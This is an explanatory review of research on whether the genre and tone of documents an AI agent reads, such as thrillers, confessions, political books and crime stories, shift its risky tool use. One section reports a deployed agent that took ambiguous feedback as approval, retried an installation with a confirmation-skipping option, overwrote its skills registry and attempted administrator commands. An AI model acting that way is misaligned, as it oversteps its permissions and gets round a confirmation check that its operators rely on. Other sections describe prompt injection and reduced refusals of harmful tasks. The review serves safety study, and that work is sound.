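# Does the genre of what an AI agent reads change how readily it takes risky actions?

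## What the question means and how a document reaches an agent's decision

An AI agent is a language model that works towards a goal by calling tools to search the web, open files, send email or run commands on a computer. As it works, it reads a lot of text that people wrote for other people, such as manuals, incident reports, forum posts and fiction. Genre is the recognisable form and style of a text, as distinct from the facts and instructions it contains. The question is whether genre alone changes how readily an agent takes risky actions. A risky action is a tool call that could cause serious or irreversible harm, or that exceeds the agent's permission, when a safer option is available.

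In prompt injection, a well-known danger for agents, an attacker hides an instruction in a web page or an email and the agent obeys it. An ordinary thriller contains no instructions to the agent, so if reading one made an agent more likely to delete a file, a defence that scans for instructions would find nothing to block.

### The agent loop

Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents*, from the company that makes the Claude models, defines an agent as a language model using tools on its own in a loop. Suppose a user asks an agent to free disk space on a database server. The loop then runs like this:

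1. The software around the model sends it the user's request and a list of the available tools.
2. The model writes a tool call, a structured request such as "search the company wiki for disk full".
3. Ordinary software runs the search. The model itself never runs anything, a point that Anthropic's *How tool use works* makes at the outset.
4. The software adds the result, perhaps a page about an earlier outage, to the conversation and sends the whole conversation back to the model.
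5. The model writes its next tool call, and the cycle repeats until it answers without calling a tool.

The page that arrives in step 4 is a retrieved document. It is now in the context window, which is all the text available to the model when it produces its next words or tool call. The window does not reset between turns, so a page fetched early in a task is normally still there when the agent decides whether to delete something. Anthropic's guide to its agent software describes a session in which an agent runs some failing tests, reads two files, edits one and runs the tests again. By the last step, the window holds the request, every tool call and every result.

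A model writes a tool call the same way it writes prose, one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and it computes the probability of each token from the text already in its context window. The transformer, the design behind these models, allows any of that text to affect the next token. It doesn't reserve one part of the window for evidence and another for background, so a document can make "delete" more probable than "ask" without telling the agent to do either.

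A document's style may be lost before the agent makes its decision. Models recall details less accurately as the context window fills. When it is nearly full, Anthropic's software replaces older messages with a summary, and a summary of a thriller would probably include the cause of the outage but not the suspense. Some systems also send a second agent to do the reading, and it returns only a digest, so the style of a page may never reach the model that makes the decision.

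In practice, a text can influence a choice without giving orders. Zheng, Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Reading Too Much into Context*, gave eight models 24 everyday decisions, each with a more and a less cautious option. In one, an arts centre has a new way of folding greeting cards and can try it on ten sets first or use it on all eighty. Before the question, the model read a bulletin about procedures in other workplaces, which had either failed after a good start or kept working. With no bulletin, the models took the less cautious option 43% of the time. The rate fell to about 19% after accounts of failure and rose to about 69% after accounts of reliability. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol went from 50% to under 1% after reading about failures.

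Zheng and colleagues think the bulletins give no reason to change the answer. That is debatable, since a report that new procedures often fail late is weak evidence for trying ten sets first. Developers commonly protect models by training them to follow the user's instructions over instructions inside a web page, but this does not cover the bulletins because they gave no instructions. Putting the bulletin in a tool result, where an agent would meet it, did not reliably help either. Four of the five models tested that way still shifted in the expected directions, though often by less. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, the move towards caution shrank from 42 percentage points to 10.

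### Facts, instructions, tone and form

All the bulletins shared one dry institutional style. Zheng and colleagues varied the reported events but not the genre, so their result concerns only one of the things a document conveys. It helps to distinguish four of them.

A text's facts are what it reports, such as which server failed, when, and what fixed it. An agent should respond to relevant facts, and a change in behaviour caused by them is not evidence of a genre effect.

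How strongly an instruction affects a model depends partly on where it appears. *Position, Role or Label?* (2026) tested conflicting instructions, first on their own and then inside realistic prompts, files and notes. OpenAI's gpt-oss models followed the instruction from the operator (whoever deploys the agent) 76 to 85% of the time when it came first and had no surrounding text, but only 46 to 70% of the time inside the longer text. An experiment on genre therefore has to keep stray instructions out of every version, including mild ones such as "always act fast".

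Emotional tone is the feeling a text conveys. Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, isolated it fairly well by placing short, mild narratives, about a foul smell or a pleasant picnic for example, before unrelated moral choices. The unpleasant narratives generally made rule-breaking answers more likely. *Can Induced Emotion Bias LLM Behaviors in Sequential Decision Making?* (2026) also reports that emotional context with no hostile intent can change parts of an agent's behaviour over a series of decisions.

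Form is everything else about how a document is written, such as first or third person, timestamps or scenes, headings, pace and vocabulary. *StoryCoder* (2026), which retells programming problems as stories, varies form experimentally. Its models first chose a genre for each problem, such as "Fantasy Adventure" or "Mathematical Mystery", and the experimenters then replaced those genres with ones that fitted badly.

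Only tone and form bear on genre. A form usually comes with a particular tone, but a confession, for example, can be written in a flat voice. So if an agent acts differently after reading a thriller than after reading a manual, the cause might be tone alone.

### One outage in three genres

Take the agent with the full disk again. Its search returns a page about an earlier outage, and that page exists in three invented versions. The incident report reads:

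> 02:14 Disk full, writes fail. 02:52 On-call engineer deletes table session_log (410 GB). 03:01 Service restored.

The thriller reads:

> At 02:14 the disk was full and every write was failing. The engineer on call watched the clock. At 02:52 she deleted session_log, all 410 GB of it, and held her breath. At 03:01 the service came back.

And the first-person confession:

> I was the engineer on call. The disk filled at 02:14, the writes failed, and my hands shook. At 02:52 I deleted session_log, 410 GB. The service came back at 03:01. I still think about it.

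The agent then looks at its own server and finds a large table called session_archive. It has one tool that runs database commands and another that sends a message to the database's owner. Nobody has given it permission to delete anything, and it has no information about whether a backup exists. The risky action is deleting the table, and the safer one is asking the owner for permission, which takes a few minutes.

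It is hard to guess whether the thriller would make an agent more or less willing to take risks, since both bold action and disaster usually come next in a thriller. The confession's last sentence hints that the deletion was a mistake. That hint is almost a new fact, so an agent that grew more careful after reading it might be responding sensibly to the hint rather than to the genre. Holding the facts fixed therefore requires checking what a reader would infer from each version, as well as comparing the times and table names.

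With that settled, the genre effect is a difference between two probabilities:

> genre effect = P(delete | task, facts, thriller) − P(delete | task, facts, incident report)

The vertical bar means "given". In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) similarly write a behavioural shift as the move from p(a | x, ∅) to p(a | x, c), where a is the chosen action, x the task, c the text the model has taken in and ∅ no added text. The genre effect instead compares two documents, because comparing one document with no added text would mix the effect of genre with the effects of the document's facts, its length and the presence of any added text.

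Both probabilities should also be averages over many documents of each kind, because a difference between one thriller and one report might only reflect the model's sensitivity to wording. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026), in *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, review evidence that models often change their answers after rewordings that keep the same meaning.

The formula measures a propensity, which is how often a model takes a kind of action when it is able to and has a choice. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young argue that multiple-choice questions are a poor guide to propensity. A questionnaire might state outright that a model will be replaced tomorrow and ask whether it would copy itself. An agent at work would find the same news in one email among others about lunch plans and a fire-safety policy, and nobody would list its options. The objection applies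 to the greeting-card experiment, where models picked A or B. In the outage example, the agent has to issue the delete command, and the attempt counts even if a permission check stops it.

### Three set-ups that are easy to confuse

Researchers have put stories in front of models in several ways, and some of the results answer a different question.

**An agent may be told that a story influences its behaviour.** In *The Power of Stories*, Großmann, Ivanova and colleagues (2025) had agents play a game in which each decides how much to pay into a common pool. Before play, most of the agents received a story introduced by the words "Your behavior is influenced by the following bedtime story". That sentence is close to an instruction, so an agent that plays in the spirit of the story may be doing as it was told. The experiment cannot separate this from an effect of the story itself.

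**A story that frames the task.** In *The Story Shapes the Agent*, Wang, Lester and Srivastava (2026) built three investigation games with the same four kinds of action and the same sequence of stages. The games are about a disease outbreak, a computer fault and a theft in a mansion. Each story gives the agent a setting and a job as a student, support engineer or detective. Agents behave differently across the games, but a detective has some reason to act differently from an engineer.

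An agent may **come across a document incidentally**, fetching a page in the course of a job and then continuing to work. Nobody says that the page should influence the agent, and the page does not define the agent's role. The agent with the full disk is in this situation, which is the only one of the three that directly raises this report's question. Geng and colleagues tested something close to it. Their models read long political texts and then had to choose between tools whose use implied a political position, but the experiment varied what the texts argued, not their genre.

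The other two designs still provide some evidence. If agents ignored stories even when told to follow them, it would be hard to believe that a page they came across in passing affected them. But a positive result in either design does not show that incidental reading has an effect.

### How large is an effect?

Suppose an experimenter runs the outage task 200 times with each version of the page. The agent deletes the table in 14 runs after the incident report and in 24 after the thriller. These invented rates, 7% and 12%, are low because *Instrumental Choices* (2026), a benchmark that gives agents realistic tools and a tempting shortcut that breaks policy, found such violations rare overall. Making the shortcut more useful to the task increased violations more than describing higher stakes did, which is some reason to expect wording alone to have modest effects.

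The simplest measure is the difference in percentage points, which is 5 points for rates of 7% and 12%. It should be reported with both rates, since going from 7% to 12% is a far larger relative change than going from 50% to 55%. Having both rates also lets readers see which one changed. When Zheng and colleagues told models to evaluate outside information critically, the effect of the discouraging bulletins shrank by about 37%. Much of this was because the models became more cautious in the comparison condition, where they saw no bulletin and their rate of less cautious choices fell from 43% to 34%.

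Cohen's d divides the difference between two averages by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual results spread. If each deletion in the outage example scores 1 and each request for permission scores 0, the standard deviation is about 0.29, so d is 0.05 / 0.29, or 0.17. Because d has no units, it can be used to compare effects on deletions, dollars and minutes, but it can also hide how much a difference matters in practice. In *The Story Shapes the Agent*, a fourth game set in a kitchen led agents to spend 21.3% of their actions talking to characters, against an average of 17.7% in the first three games. That gap is only 3.6 percentage points, but its d of 0.48 sounds considerable. *Receiver Decides Agent-to-Agent Negotiations* (2026) reports that a d of 0.17 in its framing test on bargaining agents equals about $5.66 per game. The test was large enough to detect a true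 effect of that size four times in five, but it found no clear effect.

Eta squared (η²) is the share of all the variation in the results that one factor accounts for. In the outage example it is 0.007, so genre would explain less than 1% of the variation between runs, even though it added ten deleted tables to every 200 runs. The value also depends on what else the experimenter varies. Wang and colleagues also gave their agents ten different personas, or characters to act as. For one model's share of moves between locations, persona had an η² of 0.25 and the story 0.21. With fewer or more similar personas, the story's η² would probably have been larger even if its effect were the same. For a rare and harmful action, percentage points are the easiest of the three measures to interpret.

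Experimenters who can choose among several measures after seeing the data can usually find one that looks impressive. Preregistration removes that freedom by requiring them to publicly record their hypotheses, measures and analysis before collecting data. Wang and colleagues preregistered their prediction that the kitchen game would produce more talk than the average of the other three. Preregistration matters especially here because many well-known findings on priming in people failed to replicate.

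## Agents that read long documents and then choose tools

The political reading experiment by Geng and colleagues is the closest published experiment to the outage example, although it did not test dangerous actions. It shows what a long document can do to an agent's later tool calls, and how easily ordinary variation in a model's answers can be mistaken for an effect of reading.

### Measure, read, measure again

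Geng and colleagues tested six models from 2025. Each model first answered 51 political questions by choosing between two statements, for example supporting or opposing stricter gun laws, rent control or a national ban on TikTok. It also did tasks in which each way of completing the task implied a political position. It then read a long text and repeated the same questions and tasks.

In one job, the model works at a border checkpoint with tools to list pending applicants, summarise an applicant's papers, and record a decision to approve or deny entry. In the published example, the agent denied entry to a French business traveller with no documents, and a second model, GPT-5-mini, classified the denial as support for stricter immigration controls. An officer with any political views might turn away a traveller without papers, so some of these jobs probably measure rule-following as much as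 opinion.

The experimenters used 14 texts, seven conservative and seven progressive, and cut each at 80,000 words. The conservative half included Machiavelli's *The Prince*, Burke's *Reflections on the Revolution in France* and the policy handbook *Mandate for Leadership 2025*. The progressive half included the first volume of Marx's *Capital*, Rawls's *A Theory of Justice* and a 2010 speech by Senator Bernie Sanders. The model had to summarise the parts that "fully capture the spirit of the document", which requires closer reading than an agent normally gives a page it fetched to find one command. In a separate condition, the model researched the same titles on the web and wrote a report about them.

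The table gives the percentage of answers that differed between the first and second rounds.

| Model | Stated views, after reading | Stated views, after web research | Tool choices, after reading | Tool choices, after web research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 13.5 | 1.7 | 10.1 | 9.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 18.4 | 10.6 | 17.8 | 14.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 13.0 | 9.5 | 25.6 | 23.6 |
| Grok 4 | 27.2 | 10.8 | 23.3 | 24.7 |
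| gpt-oss-120b | 6.7 | 5.3 | 15.6 | 10.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 12.2 | 10.1 | 9.1 | 8.1 |

In all six models, stated views changed less after web research than after reading. Geng and colleagues say this is because the research agents tend to collect short excerpts and summaries instead of long passages, partly due to copyright limits. Tool choices changed about as much after research as after reading. GPT-5 changed about 10% of its choices in both conditions, and Grok 4 changed slightly more after research than after reading a book.

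Longer extracts sometimes had a larger effect. Four of the models read 5,000, 20,000 or 80,000 tokens of two conservative and two progressive books. The share of changed views generally kept rising with length for the conservative books, while the progressive books changed views early or hardly at all. The experimenters chose these four books because they had already produced visible changes, so these results may overstate the usual effect of length. A longer extract also contains more arguments about more subjects, so the extra change may not come from length itself.

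### How many answers would have changed anyway?

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so a model can answer the same question differently the second time with nothing in between. Suppose it picks one of two options with probability 0.9. It gives different answers on two independent draws if it picks the usual option first and the unusual one second, or the reverse:

> 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18

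So 18% of its answers, or about nine out of 51, would change even if it read nothing. For a probability p, the figure is 2p(1 − p), which is 2% when p is 0.99, 9.5% when p is 0.95 and 25.5% when p is 0.85. Those last two values nearly span the range of tool-choice changes in the table.

Neither the paper nor its appendices report a control in which the models are asked everything twice with no reading in between, or with a neutral text of similar length. The statistical tests can't separate an effect of reading from random variation either. One set compares the average share of changed answers with zero, but that share can never be negative, so any model whose answers vary at random will tend to come out above zero. Another test shows that the models differ in how often they change, which would also happen if some were simply less consistent than others. Jiayi Geng writes in AIhub's *The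 malleable mind* (2026) that the tests suggest the shifts "are not noise but systematic", but they can't show that.

Other numbers in the paper show, at least for some models, how much of the change after reading could be random variation. After web research, GPT-5 changed only 1.7% of its stated views, and none for five of the 14 titles. Its answers to these questions are evidently very stable, so random variation can explain only a small part of its change after reading.

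The claim that reading changes tool choices is harder to defend. Gemini 2.5 Pro changed between 23% and 33% of its choices after each of the 14 texts, whether it had read Burke or Rawls. A model unaffected by the texts would produce similar figures if it made its usual choice about 85% of the time.

Grok 4 behaved differently, changing 10% of its tool choices after Simone de Beauvoir's *The Second Sex* and 70% after *On Being Conservative*. It changed between 59% and 70% of its choices after four of the seven conservative texts. Random variation is a very poor explanation for this, because the formula 2p(1 − p) can never exceed 50%. The size of the effect is less certain, because Grok's results for the individual texts average 32.5% while the main results give 23.3%, and the paper does not explain the discrepancy.

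### Gross and net change

All the percentages so far are gross changes, which count every answer that differs from the first round. Net change is what remains after movements in opposite directions cancel out. If ten answers in a hundred move to the right and ten move to the left, the gross change is 20% and the net change is zero. Random variation inflates the gross figure but, on average, does not affect the net figure.

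The gap between gross and net change is large in this study. In the appendix results, averaged across the seven progressive texts, GPT-5 changed 9.5% of its tool choices, but the net change was 0.2 percentage points. Almost as many choices moved one way as the other, which is what repeated sampling would produce. After the same texts, Gemini changed 25.7% of its choices, with a net change of 8.4 points. After the conservative texts, Grok changed about 48% of its choices, with a net move of 39.3 points towards conservative choices, so most of its changes went the same way.

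Geng and colleagues report that models' stated views moved, on balance, towards the politics of what they had read. Conservative texts had more effect than progressive ones, probably because the models started out leaning progressive. Before reading, GPT-5 took the conservative side on only about 22% of the questions, so a progressive book could change few of its answers.

The net change can be zero even when genre matters, for example if a thriller makes an agent bolder in half its tasks and more timid in the other half. Experimenters can detect this by running each task many times with and without the thriller and comparing the rates of risky choices on that task. Zheng and colleagues took this approach in their experiment on cautious choices, sampling each version of each prompt ten times.

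A gross measure can also be sound if the experimenters work out how large it would be by chance. *Read and Ignore* (2026) did this for agents that set their own tasks, some in public-service scenarios and some with no scenario. The shifts between the two settings averaged 7.5 percentage points in size. The experimenters then repeatedly shuffled the labels for which setting each run came from and recalculated the average. Only 5% of the shuffled versions gave an average above 3.6 points, so the real shifts were clearly larger than chance would produce.

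### What masking the relevant sentences showed

A book that changes a model's answers might do so through specific arguments about the issues or through something more diffuse, such as its outlook or manner. Geng and colleagues tried to separate these possibilities by ranking each book's sentences by how close they were in meaning to the topic of each political question. They did this with an embedding model, which turns text into lists of numbers so that passages with similar meanings get similar lists. They then replaced the top 10, 50, 100 or 200 sentences with "redacted content" and reran the experiment. In a companion test, the model read only the top-ranked sentences. Both tests used Grok 4 and DeepSeek-V3.1, six of the texts and ten of the questions.

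Removing the most relevant sentences did not reliably shrink the shift. Grok changed 90% of its answers after reading the intact conservative texts, 83.3% with the 50 most relevant sentences removed, and 90% with 200 removed. DeepSeek's figures ranged from 6.7% to 27.8% across the masked versions, with no clear pattern. Geng and colleagues conclude that the shifts come mainly from the "broader contextual framing" of the whole text.

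The filter was probably too weak to support that conclusion, which matters for the study of genre because style is part of framing. An 80,000-word book has about 4,000 sentences of around 20 words each, so removing 200 leaves 95% of it. Similarity to a topic is also a poor guide to whether a sentence bears on it. For example, the filter would keep a sentence praising inherited custom because it mentions neither drug laws nor same-sex marriage, even though it gives readers a reason to answer questions about both conservatively.

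The companion test also counts against the framing explanation. Ten sentences taken from the conservative texts changed 76.7% of Grok's answers, and fifty changed 90%, as many as the full texts did. Geng and colleagues write that the selected sentences failed to produce the same degree of change, which is true of some of their comparisons but not of this one. The book without the relevant sentences was also enough to change the answers, most likely because a book of political argument makes its case repeatedly. With three texts and ten questions, each percentage is based on only about 30 answers, so a single answer changes the figure by more than three percentage points.

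A test of framing would have to do the reverse, keeping Burke's argument and rewriting it in another style. Geng and colleagues' reading list includes several genres. The Sanders speech and *Progressive Wealth Taxation*, by the economist Emmanuel Saez, are roughly comparable because both are progressive texts about economic policy. Grok changed 15.4% of its tool choices after each. GPT-5 changed 12.8% after the speech and 7.7% after the Saez text, a gap of about two jobs. Neither result supports a conclusion about genre, because the comparison has only one text of each kind.

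### What neutral text can do

A neutral control text shows how much of a change comes from just having more text in the context window. *Few-Shot Degradation Is Not What It Seems* (2026) argues for such controls in related research on how worked examples in a prompt change a model's internal state. Its control is an extra run of the model on random text of the same length as the examples.

Length alone can greatly change how often agents refuse harmful tasks. In *When Refusals Fail*, Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues (2025) gave agents harmful tasks from AgentHarm, a benchmark with simulated tools, along with up to 200,000 tokens of padding. When the padding was random tokens, GPT-4.1-nano's refusal rate rose from about 5% to about 40%. Grok 4 Fast's rate fell from about 80%, though the abstract gives a final rate of about 10% and the results section describes a fall by half. A change in an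 agent's behaviour after it reads an 80,000-word book could therefore be partly due to the book's length.

Fewer refusals in this experiment do not mean that the agent did more harm, because Grok 4 Fast also lost the ability to do harmless tasks, scoring zero on them at 200,000 tokens.

Hadeliya and colleagues also used fiction as padding, in one of the few experiments to give stories to an agent with harmful tools. They collected humour, mythology, science fiction, crime and romance, and drew each passage from a randomly chosen genre. GPT-4.1-nano completed more of the harmful tasks when the padding was fiction than when it was Wikipedia articles related to the type of harm, and more with the articles than with random tokens. This could mean that fiction made the agent more willing, or only that fiction distracted it less. The Wikipedia articles differed from the fiction in subject as well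 as form, and the results do not separate genres such as crime and romance. The user also asked for the harmful task outright, so the experiment tested whether the agent would obey, not whether it would choose a dangerous shortcut on its own.

Short neutral passages seem to have a much smaller effect. In a second experiment, Zheng and colleagues had models read real Reddit comments before choosing between renting and buying a home, wind and nuclear power, or remote and office work. Comments on unrelated subjects such as baking or astronomy moved the average choice by less than 2 percentage points. Neutral comments on the topic of the choice were less reliable as controls. Comments that only described work arrangements raised the preference for remote work by 7.9 points, though with only five situations per topic, the true effect could be zero. A control text may therefore have an effect of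 its own, so it is safest to use more than one.

Another of their experiments bears more directly on style. Models had to pick the cheapest product that met a list of requirements, such as a charger of at least 65 watts, after reading reviews that covered only things like packaging and customer service. With no reviews, five models gave the wrong product an average probability of 9.1%. Praise for the wrong product raised that by 19.2 percentage points, and criticism of it raised it by 17.1. Which product the reviews discussed mattered far more than whether they praised or criticized it. If that holds more widely, what a document draws attention to may matter more than its tone, and a thriller that dwells on the moment of deletion could affect an agent just by drawing attention to deletion.

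Many agents reason before answering, but this does not clearly make them less susceptible to what they read. When Zheng and colleagues switched on the reasoning mode of one model, Qwen3-32B, in the experiment on cautious choices, reports of reliable procedures moved it 55 points towards the less cautious option, compared with 31 points when it answered directly. In 25 of the 48 reasoning traces they read, the model noted a limit to the report's evidence but still used the report to justify its choice.

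### An incident outside the laboratory

These experiments measured political choices, multiple-choice answers and obedience to harmful requests. None counted dangerous actions that an agent took on its own after incidental reading. A case report by Cuadros and Maiga (2026), *Ambient Persuasion in a Deployed AI Agent*, describes this kind of behavior in an agent that ran on Gemini 2.5 Pro, did daily work in a university lab and had unrestricted access to the command line.

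The lab's head forwarded the agent a social media thread about a command-line developer tool for discussion. The thread did not ask anyone to install anything. When he later asked for the day's insights, the agent presented the tool as the answer to a configuration problem. He replied "continué", meaning "keep talking", but the agent took this as approval and started installing. Its first attempt stopped at a confirmation prompt, so it tried again with an option that skips confirmation. That added 107 components and overwrote the registry of the agent's existing skills. It then installed a package system-wide and tried a command that needed administrator rights, which the machine blocked. Twelve minutes after the thread arrived, the lab's head noticed and told it to stop.

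Cuadros and Maiga list six features of the thread that might have encouraged action, including appeals to authority, an emphasis on how easy the tool was to install, and a sense that it was time to adopt it. Most of these are typical of the genre of enthusiastic posts about new developer tools. The logs contain no comparable installation during about two weeks of earlier work with the same access.

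But the agent had other reasons to act. Six hours earlier it had recommended "immediate installation" of the same tool, and a second agent had relayed the decision not to go ahead. It had standing instructions both to ask first when uncertain and to be resourceful before asking. The thread was also about the tool, so its facts were relevant whatever its style. Cuadros and Maiga do not claim that the thread was the sole cause, and they identified its six features only after the event. Separating the effect of its style from everything else would take repeated runs from the same starting point, some with the thread and some with dry release notes giving the same facts.

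## Stories and emotional texts read before a game, a bet or a moral judgement

Several teams have tested whether folk tales, crime stories, accounts of trauma and emotional photographs change what a model does next. After seeing this material, the models shared tokens in a game, judged whether acts were wrong, answered a questionnaire or chose between a safe and a risky investment.

### Cooperative stories and a common pool

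Großmann and colleagues used a public goods game, a standard test of cooperation in economics. Each of four agents receives ten tokens per round and decides how many to pay into a common pool. The pool then grows by half, and all four agents receive an equal share of it, whether or not they paid in. An agent's payoff for the round is

> π = T − t + m × (t₁ + t₂ + … + t_N) / N

where T is the ten tokens, t is the agent's own contribution, m is the multiplier of 1.5, N is the number of agents, and the bracket adds up everyone's contributions.

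If all four agents contribute all ten of their tokens, the pool of 40 grows to 60 and each agent gets 15. If one agent keeps its tokens while the others contribute all of theirs, the pool of 30 grows to 45 and each agent gets 11.25. The free rider still has its original ten, so it ends the round with 21.25. An agent gets back only 0.375 tokens for each token it contributes, so one that cares only about its own payoff in a single round should keep everything.

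The game lasted five rounds, and the main experiment had twelve conditions with 100 games each, all played by Llama 3.1 70B. In each of eight conditions, every agent read the same summary of a cooperative story, about 260 tokens long. Two of the other four conditions used nonsense stories, one used a plain instruction to maximise one's own reward, and one added no text. In some later games one agent never contributed, and in others each agent was randomly assigned one of the twelve conditions.

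| Text given to the agents | Share contributed, same text for all | Share contributed by the other three when one agent never pays | Tokens earned in mixed groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55% | 49% | 73.8 |
| Instruction to maximise own reward | 48% | 50% | 90.9 |
| Two nonsense stories | 66% and 72% | 60% and 60% | 70.7 and 68.4 |
| Eight cooperative stories | 71% to 96% | 55% to 72% | 63.6 to 68.2 |

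The strongest cooperative story raised contributions by 41 percentage points compared with no text. The two nonsense stories also raised them, by 11 and 17 points. The more effective nonsense story raised contributions as much as a summary of the *Odyssey* did, and the strongest cooperative story raised them 24 points more than that.

The nonsense stories may have had an effect because the instruction-like sentence that introduced every story set a homely scene, describing a bedtime story "your mother read to you every night". Großmann and colleagues note that the cooperative stories contain many words about teamwork, and that the stories were not matched for emotional tone or complexity. The stories differ in their message, but the experiment did not compare genres.

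Most of the advantage of the cooperative stories disappeared when one agent never contributed. The other three then contributed 55 to 72% after cooperative stories and 60% after either nonsense story. Events in the game seem to have mattered more than the stories the agents read before it. An agent at work also sees new results between reading a page and acting, which might weaken the page's influence in the same way.

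Großmann and colleagues report that the effect reversed in mixed groups, where agents with cooperative stories earned the least, but this experiment measured earnings, while the main one measured contributions. An agent loses a net 0.625 tokens for each token it contributes, so generous agents earn less than selfish ones in the same group. The story about an old man and his sons produced the highest contributions in matched groups and the lowest earnings in mixed ones, about 10 tokens below agents with no text. If the other players behaved alike on average, that gap corresponds to about 16 extra tokens contributed over the game, compared with about 20 in matched groups. The story therefore probably increased contributions in both kinds of group, although contributing more was rewarded only in matched ones.

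The agents also responded only weakly to the incentives. In groups of 32, an agent gets back less than 0.05 tokens for each token it contributes, yet agents given no text still contributed 54% of their tokens. A model that responds this weakly to payoffs may be unusually easy to influence with a story, and the experiment tested only one model.

### Crime stories before moral questions

*Bad company corrupts good morals* (Yu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested whether dark stories make models more tolerant of wrongdoing. Of its 300 negative narratives, 100 were homicide stories adapted from real criminal cases, and the other 200 described more ordinary wrongs, such as deception, invasion of privacy and mistreatment of vulnerable people. Ten models answered questions from the Moral Scenarios part of MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice exam, with and without narratives in front of the questions.

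After first-person homicide stories, accuracy fell from 60% to 49% for GPT-4.1-mini and from 53% to 39% for Mistral-7B. Nemotron-49B barely changed, and a few models improved slightly in some settings. Yu and colleagues interpret the improvements as unstable judgements that happened to be correct. They may be right, but they are then counting both rises and falls as evidence that the stories do harm. We would also expect small changes in both directions if extra text, whatever its content, disturbed some answers.

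The experimenters used a baseline with no text, and they report no comparison with neutral text of equal length, so length or distraction could explain the decreases. They set the models to always give their most probable answer, which removes random variation between runs but not sensitivity to a longer prompt. In the experiment by Hadeliya and colleagues, meaningless padding alone changed how often agents refused harmful tasks.

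Errors increased most on morally ambiguous questions and questions about vulnerable people, and much less where the wrong was obvious. Distraction could explain this, because it should cause the most errors where the answer was already uncertain. But stories about the mistreatment of vulnerable people reduced accuracy on questions about vulnerable people more than homicide stories did. General distraction does not predict this difference. The subject of the stories therefore probably mattered, but this does not show that their genre did.

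Lower accuracy can mean that a model has become either stricter or more lenient, because an accuracy score counts both kinds of mistake the same way. Yu and colleagues describe Mistral-7B as over-defensive, meaning that it began to condemn harmless behaviour, while the GPT models and DeepSeek-V3.2 became more tolerant of mild wrongdoing. The two largest falls quoted above therefore seem to have opposite causes. If the same changes carried over to an agent with a full disk, one model might refuse to delete even temporary files, while the other might delete the table.

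The team also tested the stories in simulated counselling, education, medicine, and legal and financial advice, partly through a talking avatar. In one published example, after reading stories about hidden assets and courts that failed the vulnerable, the model changed its divorce advice from dividing property fairly to shielding it through trusts before negotiations began. This is closer to harmful conduct than an exam answer is, but the stories were about the same problem as the request, so a model could reasonably take them as information about the user's situation. The published conversations are illustrations and do not show how often the model gave such advice.

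### First-person and third-person telling

One comparison in the same paper largely avoids the problem of length. Yu and colleagues tested first-person narratives against third-person descriptions with the same meaning. The first-person versions reduced accuracy more in several models, and in some settings the drop was up to 18% larger.

Changing "I" to "he" barely changes a story's events or length, so this comparison is the closest these experiments come to a test of form. It is also directly relevant to the invented confession about the deleted table. Yu and colleagues suggest that a model drawn into a first-person story takes on some of the narrator's values to stay consistent with the story.

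A simpler explanation is that the model may take the user to be the criminal when a question follows an opening such as "I committed" and a crime. The pronoun would then change what the model believes about the user, and a different answer could be a sensible response. A confession that an agent finds on a company wiki clearly belongs to somebody else, so the effect might be weaker there or disappear. Testing this would require repeating the experiment with both versions inside a document by a named author.

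### Anxious texts, biased answers and questionnaire scores

Research on emotional texts began with older models. In *Inducing anxiety in large language models can induce bias*, Coda-Forno, Witte and colleagues (2023) gave twelve models a 21-item anxiety questionnaire designed for people. They kept the six that answered consistently when the options were reordered and the questions reworded. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 then wrote passages of about 100 words, some about things that would make them anxious and some about neutral facts. All six models scored higher on anxiety when the questions followed an anxious passage than when they followed a neutral one.

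The team then measured bias with questions that invite a stereotype, such as whether a grandfather or his grandson was uncomfortable using a phone to book a cab. The text gave no way to know, so any answer other than "cannot be determined" counted as biased.

Their regression estimated how each kind of passage changed the odds of a biased answer, compared with no passage. Neutral passages multiplied the odds by about 2 (a log-odds coefficient of 0.71), and anxious passages by about 1.9 (0.62). If a model gave biased answers 30% of the time without a passage, neutral passages would raise that to about 47% and anxious passages to about 44%. These figures exclude a separate term for how anxious each passage made the questionnaire answers. Each one-unit rise in that score multiplied the odds by about 1.08.

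So a passage about a neutral fact roughly doubled the odds of a biased answer, and anxiety added little. Yu and colleagues compared crime stories only with no text. If Coda-Forno and colleagues had done the same with anxious passages, they would have attributed to anxiety an effect that almost any passage produced. GPT-4 and Claude-1, two of the least biased models, did not show the small link between anxiety scores and bias. The team suspected that both models had seen the test questions in training, which OpenAI had confirmed for GPT-4.

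A 2025 experiment produced much larger changes, but only in questionnaire answers. Ben-Zion, Witte and colleagues gave GPT-4 a 20-item questionnaire about current anxiety, scored from 20 to 80 (*Assessing and alleviating state anxiety in large language models*). GPT-4 averaged 30.8 with no text beforehand, which would mean little or no anxiety in a person. The average rose to 67.8 after first-person accounts of traumatic events, each about 300 words long. It was 44.4 when a relaxation exercise followed the accounts.

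Unlike Yu and colleagues, this team used neutral texts of equal length, one about legislatures with two chambers and one from a vacuum-cleaner manual. The text about legislatures gave lower scores than every trauma narrative, so length cannot account for the rise. The five narratives had the same style but described different events, and changing the events moved scores by more than 15 points, from 61.6 for a car accident to 77.2 for a military scene. A test of genre would instead keep the events the same and change the style.

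Ben-Zion and colleagues say they use "state anxiety" as a metaphor. Their prompt asked GPT-4 to answer according to its "current state", as a person would report feelings in the moment. They did not measure whether GPT-4 then acted differently.

### Can a questionnaire reveal a state?

Models learn from text that includes accounts of trauma, clinical questionnaires and descriptions of how traumatised people answer them. GPT-4 could therefore give high scores after an ambush story because high scores usually follow such stories in writing. *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?* (Schulz and Scheuber, 2026) presents a way to examine this explanation.

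Models from three other developers read the texts from the GPT-4 experiment and estimated the score a person would report afterwards. All three predicted the rise after the trauma texts and the fall after the relaxation texts, in direction and approximate size. The models reported no knowledge of the original study. General knowledge of human writing is enough to predict the scores, and a model in an anxious state would give the same ones, so the scores cannot show whether GPT-4 was in anything like that state.

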